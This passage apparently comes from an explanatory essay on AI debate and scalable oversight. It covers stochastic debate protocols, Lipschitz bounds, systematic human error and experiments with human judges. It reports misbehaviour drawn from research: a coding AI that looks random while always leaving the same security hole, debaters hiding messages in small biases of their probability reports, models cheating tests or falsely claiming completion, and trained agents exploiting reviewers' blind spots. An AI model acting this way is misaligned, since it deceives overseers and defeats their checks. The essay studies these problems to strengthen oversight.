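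We can test this against the referee study by treating its 29 analyses as the plans that pass. A football league that wanted to hear that referees are fair could always get that answer by picking one of the nine analyses with no significant effect. Under the game, it would get that answer 31% of the time. This removes the league's power to steer the result, which is the purpose of the proposal. But the researcher who asks the question now gets a yes or no by lottery, and even a fair lottery doesn't tell her which of the conflicting analyses is right.

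The protection against harm also has limits. Hilton and colleagues assume that every bad output is a good one with subtle flaws, which could be removed without lowering the score much. At least half of Alice's outputs should then be good. If exactly half are bad and she gives twenty separate pieces of advice, a plot that needs all twenty to be bad succeeds about once in a million times, but one that needs only a single bad piece is almost certain to succeed. The proposal is therefore meant for low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster.

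Their assumption can also fail because of M itself. If M accepts only plans that measure exam scores, and what matters is how much students remember a year later, every passing plan measures the wrong thing. Bob has no better plan to offer, and choosing a passing plan at random doesn't help. Random choice protects against an AI system that misuses the freedom M leaves, but not against the author's mistakes in writing M.

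A commenter on the proposal raised a different problem. If Bob's tests did identify evil outputs, he could reverse them and label the good outputs evil. Alice could then avoid losing only by producing evil outputs about half the time, even if she would otherwise have produced none. The reply was that reversed tests should matter less than this suggests, because Bob does better with tests that make finer distinctions, and outputs that are bad in many ways at once tend to look bad. The commenter preferred to penalise the system for departing from what a human would have written. Another reply said this would limit the system to roughly human ability and require a continuing supply of human work.

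Hilton and colleagues say they don't know how well the game works with limited computing power, and they call for experiments. They also worry that with simpler methods, a system can look random without being any safer. For example, a coding system could vary its variable names while always leaving the same security hole. An AI analyst could likewise reword its plan every time and never change the six-week rule.

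Running all the passing plans may be more useful to the researcher than drawing one. Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for published studies. One AI agent lists the reasonable choices, another removes the invalid ones before any results exist, a third runs every remaining combination, and a fourth checks the work. It costs tens of dollars per paper. Across ten management studies, the published conclusion kept its direction and remained statistically significant in anywhere from none to more than three quarters of the valid analyses. In all ten, the analysis that overturned the conclusion had passed the validity check.

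A program of this kind would replace "some plan passes" with, for example, "at least 90% of the passing plans agree". The answer to the caffeine question would then be neither yes nor no, which is more honest than either. But people still have to choose the 90% threshold and write the rules for a valid analysis. In Gao and Xiao's system, the second agent applies criteria that Simonsohn and colleagues published in 2020, and people set the scope and decide what a sensitive result means.

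### Who checks the program

The next step is to check M as well. Suppose a client has both contract programs and isn't sure which to use. She could write a third program, M₂, that takes a contract program as input and sends O two questions about it: "Does it check whether each clause is clear? Does it check whether any two clauses conflict?" M₂ would reject the first contract program and pass the second, and a debate could establish this with a single human answer.

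M₂ catches the first program's omission only because M₂'s author thought of conflicts between clauses. If she had not, M₂ would have passed both programs, just as the first program passed the contract. Neither program for the contract checks whether the supplier can afford to pay for late delivery, and M₂ doesn't either. A fourth program could check M₂ for omissions, but its author might overlook the same thing.

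HCH, Christiano's idealised process in which Hugh consults copies of himself, seems to avoid this problem because Hugh writes his own sub-questions as he goes along. A copy who notices the conflict between clauses 2 and 5 can ask about it without being told to. Hugh's own thinking then serves as the program, so whether anyone asks about late delivery depends on whether Hugh would think of it.

The regress is less hopeless in practice than it seems in theory, because people can reuse a program once they have checked it. A hundred lawyers could each spend forty hours looking for gaps in M, which would add 4,000 hours to the 8,300 that lawyers needed in the earlier example of training on 100,000 contracts. They could also try M on old contracts that ended in court and see whether it would have found the clauses that caused the disputes. No theorem guarantees that they would find every gap, but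 this would test M against what happened to real contracts, which no debate about M's output can do.

The checking eventually has to end with a person who reads a program and decides that it is good enough, without a further program to guide her decision. The supplier's lawyer might approve a program with only the five questions about clarity, while the buyer's lawyer insists on adding the ten about conflicts.

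## What counts as correct when human answers vary

The supplier's lawyer and the buyer's lawyer may also disagree about a single question, such as whether clause 4 is clear. The debates described so far assume this never happens. If nine lawyers in ten find clause 4 clear, an honest A records "yes", but V may ask the tenth lawyer, and A then loses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for disagreement by making the oracle O stochastic. It answers yes to each question z with probability P[O(z) = 1], and every answer is a new random draw. If 90% of lawyers find clause 4 clear and V asks one picked at random, the probability of a yes is 0.9. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) states that the draws are independent even for repeated questions. A real lawyer would remember her first answer, so V has to pick a lawyer at random again for each draw.

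The earlier protocols still work for a question about one person's judgment, such as "Does the client's own lawyer find clause 4 clear?", if that person's answer is stable.

### A range with no correct answer

Because O's answers are random, M's output is random too. To decide a language L, M must therefore output yes with probability above 2/3 on every input in L and below 1/3 on every input outside it.

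The definition gives no correct answer when M's probability of outputting yes is between 1/3 and 2/3. If M outputs yes on some contract half the time, that contract can't be classed as in L or outside it. The theorem then doesn't apply to M unless we exclude such contracts from the inputs. The thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3 are a convention, but there must be some gap between them, because no practical number of trials can reliably distinguish a probability of 50.001% from 49.999%.

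How many disputes fall into the gap depends on M. Suppose M asks one person at random and outputs her answer. A question then has no correct answer if between a third and two thirds of people would say yes. If M picks one judge from a court of nine, even a 6–3 split leaves no correct answer, because six ninths is exactly 2/3 and the definition requires more. Of the 29 teams that analysed the referee data, 20 (69%) found a significant effect, so a program that picked one team at random would have yes as its correct answer. With one fewer, the share would have been 65.5%, and there would have been no correct answer.

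M can narrow the gap by polling more people. If it polls 101 people and outputs the majority answer, only questions with between about 48% and 52% support have no correct answer. With 10,001 people, the range shrinks to between 49.8% and 50.2%. The remaining disputes divide people almost evenly, and might include whether a child's electric toy car counts as a vehicle.

A program that requires many separate approvals is much more delicate. Suppose M asks a randomly chosen lawyer about each of 400 clauses and outputs yes only if all the answers are yes:

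| Share of lawyers who approve each clause | Probability that M outputs yes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 67% | yes |
| 99.8% | 45% | none |
| 99.7% | 30% | no |

If one lawyer in a thousand changes their judgment, the correct answer can go from "acceptable" to no correct answer at all, and if a second lawyer does the same, it can become "unacceptable".

A question falls in the gap when human answers are too divided for the program to define a correct one. On the constitutive reading, the program's output is what makes an answer correct, so a question in the gap has no correct answer. On the evidential reading, the output is only evidence of the correct answer, so the question may still have one. For example, if 60% of people think that 91 is prime, a program that asks one person defines no correct answer, even though 91 is not prime (it is 7 × 13).

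### A debate about probabilities

Random answers also change what A has to write down, because M no longer has a single true transcript. If A could choose the answers, it could record a yes for every clause of the contract in the table's last row. Each yes would match what nearly every lawyer says about that clause, so B would have no false step to point out, even though the correct answer for the whole contract is no.

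The stochastic protocol therefore makes A state probabilities and leaves the answers to chance. A claims that M outputs yes with probability at least 2/3, B disputes this, and they go through M's run one step at a time:

1. A states the probability p̂ that the next entry is a yes, given the earlier entries that it depends on.
2. A and B jointly draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The entry is yes if the number is at most p̂, and no otherwise.
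4. B may stop the debate at this point and object to p̂. V then puts the question to many people picked at random. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to p̂, and B wins if it isn't.
5. If B never objects, the last entry decides the debate, and A wins if it is a yes.

For the joint draw, each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a number, then they add the two numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.62 and 0.55 add up to 1.17, which becomes 0.17. If A had said 0.75, the entry would be a yes. If one number is random and the other doesn't depend on it, the result is also random, so a dishonest debater can't steer it. The protocol therefore needs cross-examination with copies that can't communicate.

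Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with the caffeine review. A leaves out a study and states a 3/4 probability that a human would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If B objects, V sends the question to human raters. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

A would lose if 95% of the raters saw the flaw, even though that is a stronger reason to leave the study out. In this protocol, an honest report is an accurate prediction of how the raters would answer, even if they would misjudge the study. Suppose the study's results depend on a spreadsheet error that A has found but only one rater in ten would notice. Unless M's question points out the error, the honest report is 10%. If A reports 100% because the study really is flawed, B can object and win.

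B can object to the probability behind a draw, but not to its outcome. Even if A correctly reports 3/4, the debate has a one in four chance of continuing as if the study had no flaw.

### How sensitive the program may be

V estimates each disputed probability from a sample, so it can't detect very small errors, and these can add up. Suppose 99.8% of lawyers approve each of the 400 clauses, and a dishonest A reports 99.9% every time. Each report is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but together they raise the chance of a final yes from 45% to 67%.

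The theorem deals with this by limiting how strongly M may react to small changes. Definition 6.1 in the 2023 paper calls M K-Lipschitz at O if the following holds for every input x and every other oracle O′:

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × max |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

The maximum is over all questions z. If K is 3 and O′ differs from O by at most one percentage point on any question, M's chance of outputting yes differs by less than three percentage points. A's reports behave like O′, a slightly distorted version of the real judges, so K limits how much undetected errors can change M's chance of outputting yes.

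For a program that asks one question and outputs the answer, K is about 1. For the 400-clause program with 99.9% approval, K is at least about 330, because raising approval by 0.1 percentage points, to 100%, raises the chance of a yes by 33 percentage points.

If a K-Lipschitz program M decides L in T steps with questions of length l, then L has an (O(K²T log T), O(K² + l log T), O(K²))-debate protocol with cross-examination, with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5 (Theorem 6.2). The honest debater therefore wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result raises this to about 99%.

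The 3/5 and 2/5 come from accounting for the possible errors. If M outputs yes with probability 2/3, the proof subtracts 1/150 for small errors in A's reports and multiplies by 49/50 twice to allow for unlucky samples, which leaves about 63%, just above 3/5. If M outputs yes with probability 1/3, the proof adds 1/150, 1/25 and 1/50, which gives exactly 2/5.

The same calculation applies to probabilities inside the gap. If M outputs yes half the time, an honest A wins at least 47% of debates, and an honest B limits A to 57%, so the result is little better than a coin toss. B is right to dispute A's claim, since 1/2 is less than 2/3, but being right gives B no guaranteed advantage. Because a single debate always ends with a winner, a designer would have to run the debate many times to notice that A wins about half of them and report that the question has no settled answer.

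### Twenty million raters

The printed proof sets d to 150K, rounded up. V takes a sample of size r = 192 d² log 100, where log is the natural logarithm, and accepts A's probability if it differs from the share in that sample by less than 1/(4d).

For K = 1, d is 150, the tolerance is 1/600, and r is about 19.9 million. V therefore accepts A's claim that 75% of raters would call the caffeine study flawed only if the share in V's sample is between 74.83% and 75.17%. At five minutes per answer, settling one objection would take more than 1.6 million hours of human time, which the theorem still counts as O(1).

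If the relevant judges are 1,000 lawyers whose answers don't change, V can query each lawyer once and reuse the answers, so 20 million draws need at most 1,000 human answers. The 20 million figure comes from the proof's loose bound on sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, gives the same guarantee with about 3.3 million draws.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof by computer. The constants in that version differ from the printed ones, and the researchers advise anyone who is unsure to "trust the formalized constants". The 20 million figure therefore reflects one written proof and shouldn't be read as what a real debate would require.

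The Lean version has a narrower scope than the paper's theorem. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description accompanying the code, this version focuses on correctness, and the only resource it counts is questions to the oracle. It also replaces the two debaters' joint draw with a random number from outside. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) described the theorem as fairly simple and the paper as "just a baby step". When a reader asked about the figure 3/5, Irving replied that it was a probability of success and only had to be greater than 1/2.

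Even with better constants, doubling K would require V to detect errors half as large, which takes a sample four times the size. The debaters' work grows in the same way, because the protocol has them estimate each probability from simulated answers. For K = 1 and a run of 10,000 steps, the printed formula requires about 60 million simulated answers per step, although a language model might be able to state a probability directly.

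V's tolerance also gives A some freedom, since several slightly different reports would all pass. Holland and colleagues show that A can use this freedom to convey information unrelated to the question, for example by making its probabilities slightly too high to send one message and slightly too low to send another. Small biases don't affect who wins, but the information they carry can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Holland and colleagues propose an extra check for discrepancies that persist from step to step, which narrows the range of biases that pass but requires more work from the verifier.

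### Close votes

People settle many questions of judgment by vote, so it matters how large K is for a program that asks T people the same question and outputs the majority answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't calculate this value, but we can derive it from their definition.

One person's vote changes the result only if everybody else is tied. Suppose M asks 101 people and opinion is evenly divided. For any one person, the other 100 split 50–50 about 8% of the time. If everyone becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to say yes, the chance of a yes majority rises by about 101 × 0.08 × 0.1, or 0.8 points. That is eight times the original change, so K is about 8. For an evenly divided question and any large odd T, the same reasoning gives K ≈ √(2T/π).

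If 90% of people say yes, the other 100 are almost never tied, so a small change in opinion has no noticeable effect. But Definition 6.1 also covers large changes. If support fell from 90% to 42%, a yes majority would go from almost certain to about 5% likely. That 48-point drop would change the output's probability by 95 points, which makes K about 2.

| Share who say yes | K with 101 people | K as the number of people grows |
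|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 8 | keeps growing, in proportion to √T |
| 60% | about 5.5 | approaches 10 |
| 90% | about 2 | approaches 2.5 |

As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, the theorem saves work only if K grows more slowly than √T, because V asks roughly K² questions while M asks up to T. This condition fails when people are evenly divided on a question, because K² is then about 0.64T and the number of questions V asks grows in proportion to the number M asks. With the printed constants, V would consult about 13 million people for each one that M consults.

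With 90% agreement, K stays below 2.5 however many people vote, so V's sample becomes smaller than M's once there are enough voters. With the printed constants, that takes more than 124 million. But the proof uses the Lipschitz condition only for oracles that differ from O by less than 1/d. If a million people vote and 90% say yes, opinion could shift by 39 points without endangering the majority. Setting 1/d to 0.39 in the formula for r then gives about 5,800 draws. Agreement therefore lets V check a large vote with relatively few draws, whether or not the people who agree are right.

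These savings require agreement on every input, because Definition 6.1 uses a single K for all of them. One question that splits people 53 to 47 raises K for 101 voters to nearly 8, even if every other input is uncontroversial.

Voting can also greatly reduce K for the 400-clause program. With one lawyer per clause and 99.9% approval, K² is more than 100,000, although M makes only 400 queries. If M sends each clause to 101 lawyers and takes the majority answer, K falls from about 330 to about 2.6. M now makes 40,400 queries, but the debaters predict almost all of the answers. Extra lawyers hardly helped with the robust programs that Chen and colleagues use, because that kind of robustness allows all the changed answers to fall on the same clause. They help here because K measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the probability of each answer, and such changes rarely alter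 a clear majority.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result about close votes in a different model, in which every sub-question has a fixed true answer. If Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support her conclusion when in fact most don't, at least a quarter of the papers she counts in favour must be false entries. Bob therefore has at least a 25% chance of catching her if he checks one of the papers she counted, chosen at random. If she claims 50 papers out of 99, one false entry is enough to reverse the majority, and a random check finds it only 2% of the time.

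They measure this sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, which is 4 in the two-thirds case and corresponds to Bob's one chance in four. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problem if it treats human judgment as a black box, so close votes are difficult for all such protocols. Their solution lets Bob object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he demonstrates this, Alice loses, even if exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her and she has counted them correctly.

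## What follows when human judgments are systematically wrong

Polling more people gives V a better estimate of how people answer a question, but it doesn't make each person's answer more accurate. Suppose a program needs 100 correct answers, and each person has a 1% chance of getting each question wrong, independently of everyone else. If M asks one person per question, all 100 answers are right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Asking three people and taking the majority raises this to 97%.

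Voting doesn't help when people make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose clause 7 of a contract charges 1% interest a week, compounded weekly, on any unpaid bill. M queries O on whether a bill left unpaid for a year would grow by less than 60%. Nine in ten people multiply 1% by 52, get 52%, and answer yes. The true figure is 68%, so the right answer is no.

| People asked per question | Chance that all 100 answers are right, if errors are random | Chance that the majority is right about clause 7 |
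|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 10% |
| 3 | 97% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.9% |

Voting makes the wrong answer about clause 7 almost certain, and debate then enforces that answer, as it enforced the 1850 panel's approval of bloodletting.

Theorem 6.2 lets O's answers vary at random but takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't cover systematic errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two versions of the problem as open. In the first, O may be wrong on any small subset of queries. In the second, O may make any kind of error, but only on a randomly selected subset. The first version is harder, since all the errors may fall on the few queries that decide the output. It is also more realistic, because people make systematic errors on some topics, such as compound interest.

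### A model of a judge who makes mistakes

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes a possible approach to the first version, which he developed at UK AISI. He models human judgment as a map from questions to distributions over answers:

O: X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. For the question about clause 7, O returns "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1.

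Irving assumes that M^O is correct in the sense of being safe to act on. M must therefore handle all errors in human judgment, by querying enough people to correct for random errors and by finding different questions where people are systematically wrong. For clause 7, M could query O only about whether the clause charges interest on interest, then do the arithmetic itself.

As Irving says, this is a lot to require of M. He thinks a designer is more likely to have a program N that would be safe if O made no errors, or only random ones, but isn't safe with real people. He therefore adds an assumption about people, claim G, that O is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ. The designer doesn't need to know which questions O gets wrong. The designer can then use claim G either to build a more robust program M out of N or to change the rules of the debate.

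Irving's new rule gives Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, a limited power to overrule the judge:

1. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks every possible question with a 1 (reject) or a 0 (accept).
2. R may reject at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ. In symbols, P[R(x) = 1] ≤ ε when x is drawn from μ.
3. If the debate puts a rejected question to O, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

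Suppose μ gives equal weight to 1,000 questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can reject ten. If people are wrong about ten or fewer, Bob can reject those and supply the right answers, so Alice can't win by relying on the mistakes. But Bob can also reject ten questions that people answer correctly and supply false answers, so Alice needs an argument that survives any ten changes. Irving concludes that if both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

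This resembles the condition on robust programs and has the same drawback. If M outputs yes only when all 400 clauses pass, and μ gives equal weight to the 400 questions, an ε of 0.25% lets Bob change one answer, which is enough to make M reject any good contract.

### Which questions the error rate covers

Irving considers two choices for μ: the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive, and the induced distribution of questions that reach people in debates once the debaters have learned to play well.

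The questions that reach lawyers in a debate may be very different from those they answer in ordinary practice. Suppose lawyers are wrong about 1,000 of every million questions in ordinary practice. A dishonest Alice needs only one of those questions, and training rewards her for finding it. In the extreme case, lawyers could be wrong about every question that reaches them in a debate and still be 99.9% accurate in ordinary practice. Developers can learn which questions come up in debates by watching trained debaters, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

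R is also far too large to write down, since questions 2,000 bits long would need 2²⁰⁰⁰ marks. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once Bob has seen the question under debate. Whenever the debate reaches a question for O, Cliff decides whether to reject it and then returns to his saved state, so that he can't adapt his choices as the debate goes on. The protocol also tests Cliff on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. This test takes no human time, because only Cliff has to answer.

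However, Cliff has to know in advance which questions to reject anywhere in the debate, which Irving says could be very hard. He considered building up Cliff's choices during the debate instead, but the same question to O may come up in different branches of the argument, and he doesn't know how to divide the permitted rejections among them. It is also unclear how much of the result still holds when the debaters have limited computing power, because Bob could then reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

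### How to set the error rate

Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving replied that there are roughly two options. One is the comparison with a team of experts who have more time, but this also requires knowing μ, which he concedes is hard. The other, which he admits "isn't amazing", is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its intended work, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little.

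The second option measures how much error the system can guard against while still doing useful work, which may be less than the error people actually make. If the system stops doing useful work at an ε of 1% and people are wrong 2% of the time, the designer will set ε below 1%, and the guarantee will fail without warning.

Wei Dai also doubted that many claims have arguments robust enough to survive Bob's changes. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that knows whether any program eventually stops, and spreading μ evenly over all programs. If Alice and Bob are debating a single program, the questions relevant to it are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can reject them all. The same would happen with a contract if μ covered every question about every contract, and Alice would lose even with a true claim. Irving's reply dealt only with the choice of ε. A designer could stop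 Bob from rejecting every relevant question by measuring ε over the questions that might come up about the contract being debated, but would then need to know how often people are wrong about those.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that researchers need a much more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or ill, and many of these errors are roughly random. Errors from manipulation, such as flattery, can all point in the direction the manipulator wants. A single ε does not distinguish between the two kinds, although errors from manipulation are far more useful to a dishonest debater.

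### How well people judge single steps

The research organisation Ought (2020) ran an early experiment close to what the theorems require, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Some judges saw a smaller claim with its quotations, while others saw the main claim and had to assume that the smaller claims were true. The argument passed only if every step passed.

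Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When other judges assessed the full arguments step by step, their combined verdicts accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and the rule was very strict. A step passed only if nearly all its judges put its probability above 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, which passed a step if about three quarters of its judges put its probability above 50%, the verdicts accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

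Some of the error was random, because judges disagreed widely about the same step. But they also tended to err in the same direction, with an average estimate above 50% for most steps, including steps that supported false claims. In eight of the nine false claims that were accepted, judges had overlooked missing evidence.

One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made the claim seem likely. Only the full review made clear that the characters were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. Every judge who saw the same short quotations had the same reason to answer wrongly, so asking more judges would not have helped. A program M can cause the same kind of error by showing O a clause without the definitions it depends on. Ought suggested dividing arguments into simpler steps and letting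 the second expert explain objections in words, but had not tested either change.

More recent experiments examine what happens when judges know an AI system's answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) begins by reanalysing an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone. This result seemed to show that people can spot a model's mistakes by questioning it.

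On the factual questions, however, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. People did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 70% of the time on the rest. Together they score 79%, even though the person found no flaws in the model's reasoning. The gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, since harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, where people couldn't already know the answer because they had too little time to read the story.

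Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have answered these unaided, and the model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them first read model-written arguments for both answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that the researchers also told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning, which made no measurable difference. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model. Afterwards, those who had not read the two arguments scored 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had read them scored 73%, which did not differ significantly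 from the model's score. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In the second experiment, participants had more time and could use outside sources. The 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. The researchers told them GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half the participants also received six research suggestions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

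The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller in those cases. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The quality of the suggestions may explain why they didn't help. On the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts considered only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

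Voting can't repair this kind of shared error, because everyone read the same wrong answer before starting. Doubly-efficient debate could avoid part of the problem, because V can ask O whether clause 4 is clear without revealing what A recorded. But Recchia and colleagues point out that judges may guess what a capable system would say even if nobody tells them. They also stress that they tested simple methods on people without expert knowledge, and that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They did not test a debate with several rounds.

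Debate may help people correct their mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that it did so in experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, but that results for AI judges were mixed. In one set-up, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The human judges in these experiments could follow the arguments, whereas in doubly-efficient debate the human sees only the question that M asks, so the theorems can't assume that B will persuade the human to correct a mistake.

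### Errors that collect where reviewers miss them

Training can make these mistakes matter more. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to have AI agents take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents would produce evidence for an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation of AI systems isn't pursuing hidden goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong, even if the agents have no hidden goals themselves.

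Some tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to a more advanced one. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice but aren't trained to avoid the rest. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in its early reports, and reviewers notice 90 of them. Training cuts those 90 to 5 and leaves the other 10 alone. The agent now makes only 15 errors, but reviewers miss two thirds of them, up from a tenth. Training could even add errors that reviewers miss, if those errors make the work look better.

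AI agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many errors like these fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with harder tasks, where nobody has yet measured how many errors reviewers miss.

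A debate should do better than a lone reviewer, because B gains by pointing out errors that the reviewer would have overlooked. But B wins only if O gives the right answer when V asks about the disputed step. So the errors that survive training are the ones that people miss even when they examine that step, as most people do with clause 7. This is Irving's worry about the induced distribution again, and training can lead a debater to these errors even if the debater intends no harm.

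Bowkis and colleagues' second argument applies even if every piece of research is sound. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. But if the papers share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten mislead when it is false, the chance is at least 5%. The papers may share errors because the same AI model wrote them, the same reviewers approved them, or they use the same methods and concepts.

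Comparing the papers two at a time can miss dependence among them. When two fair coins are tossed, there are three facts to record: how the first lands, how the second lands, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on one another in the same way.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols don't solve this problem. Debate typically breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if every step is true, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. If the program M multiplies the ten papers' error rates as though they were independent, an honest debater has to defend the result. M could instead consult human judgment, O, about how closely the papers' errors are related, but people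 are likely to judge that badly too. Bowkis and colleagues still think breaking a task into parts is useful if people judge the parts better than the whole. They leave open how often this is true of alignment research.

### Changing the program, the judge, or neither

If the program's author knows where people go wrong, the most direct remedy is to change the program. M can calculate the compound interest itself, or show O the definitions along with the clause. Bob's power to reject answers is meant for errors whose location is unknown, but the designer has to supply ε. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice loses if her argument is too sensitive to small errors. This rule guards against a few wrong answers, but it doesn't help if people misjudge most of the papers she cites because those papers all use the same flawed method.

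Other remedies change the judge. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, proposes studying whether training signals improve if raters discuss their answers, take more time, get help from AI systems, or have their answers weighted by confidence. For clause 7, discussion could help, because the one person in ten who remembers the interest on interest can explain it to the others. Weighting by confidence would help only if that person is much surer than the nine who multiplied by 52. All of these are open questions in the agenda, including whether more time for reflection would help or hurt, since raters would then have time for fewer answers.

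Each change to the judge replaces O with a different oracle, and debate enforces the new oracle's answers as faithfully as it did the old one's. To find out whether the new oracle is better, researchers need correct answers from another source. For clause 7, a calculator can supply them. UK AISI's agenda assumes that the quality of an AI system's output can be known, at least in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately.

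Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, read the debate theorems as treating human judgments as the definition of what is correct. In their own model, every statement is true or false whatever the human thinks, and the human may make mistakes when checking it. A person questions a single AI system and accepts its claim after enough successful checks, but rejects it as soon as one fails. If each check exposes a false claim at least one time in four, a false claim survives ten checks at most 6% of the time and twenty checks at most 0.3%. But if the person wrongly fails a true claim in 2% of checks, they end up rejecting it 18% of the time with ten checks and 33% with twenty. Whoever uses the model has to supply these error rates, so they face the same difficulty that Wei Dai raised about ε.

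Researchers can measure such rates where experts already know the answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on whether each is correct and, for most of the flawed ones, what the error is. Researchers can use these notes to check whether a judge who rejects a solution has found the real mistake. This matters because a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and some of the programming examples include arguments with this fault. Where experts marked solutions sentence by sentence, the evaluation leaves out any sentence on which no majority agreed.

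Bowkis and colleagues suggest two tests for alignment research. Researchers could use tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, or finished research projects whose results came out too late to be in a model's training data. The first would show whether a remedy for systematic error brings ordinary judges closer to the experts, but not whether it corrects a mistake the experts share. The second could reveal such a mistake, but only on questions somebody has since answered.

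## When the program's full run is too long to write out

In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater has to run M in full. That is easy for 400 clauses and still manageable for 10,000. But an AI system may reach some answers quickly by a method that people can't follow, when the method they can follow would take far too long.

Suppose a client asks whether a supply contract will still suit its needs in ten years. An AI system that has learned from millions of contracts and disputes might spot a risky combination of terms in a few steps. A lawyer couldn't check those steps, because they are calculations on a neural network's internal numbers. A version of the reasoning that she could check might have to go back over much of the material the system learned from.

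*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post that extends the model of doubly-efficient debate, describes the problem by comparing two step counts. The AI system takes t steps, which people can't judge, and the version that people can judge takes T steps. T might be about the size of a language model's entire training data, while t is only T^(1/100). The O(T log T) bound on the honest debater's work would still be correct, but no system could do that much work.

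### How long the human version can be

A stronger objection would be that some of what AI systems do has no version that humans could judge. The 2024 post answers this with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so the human version can be at most polynomially longer than the AI system's.

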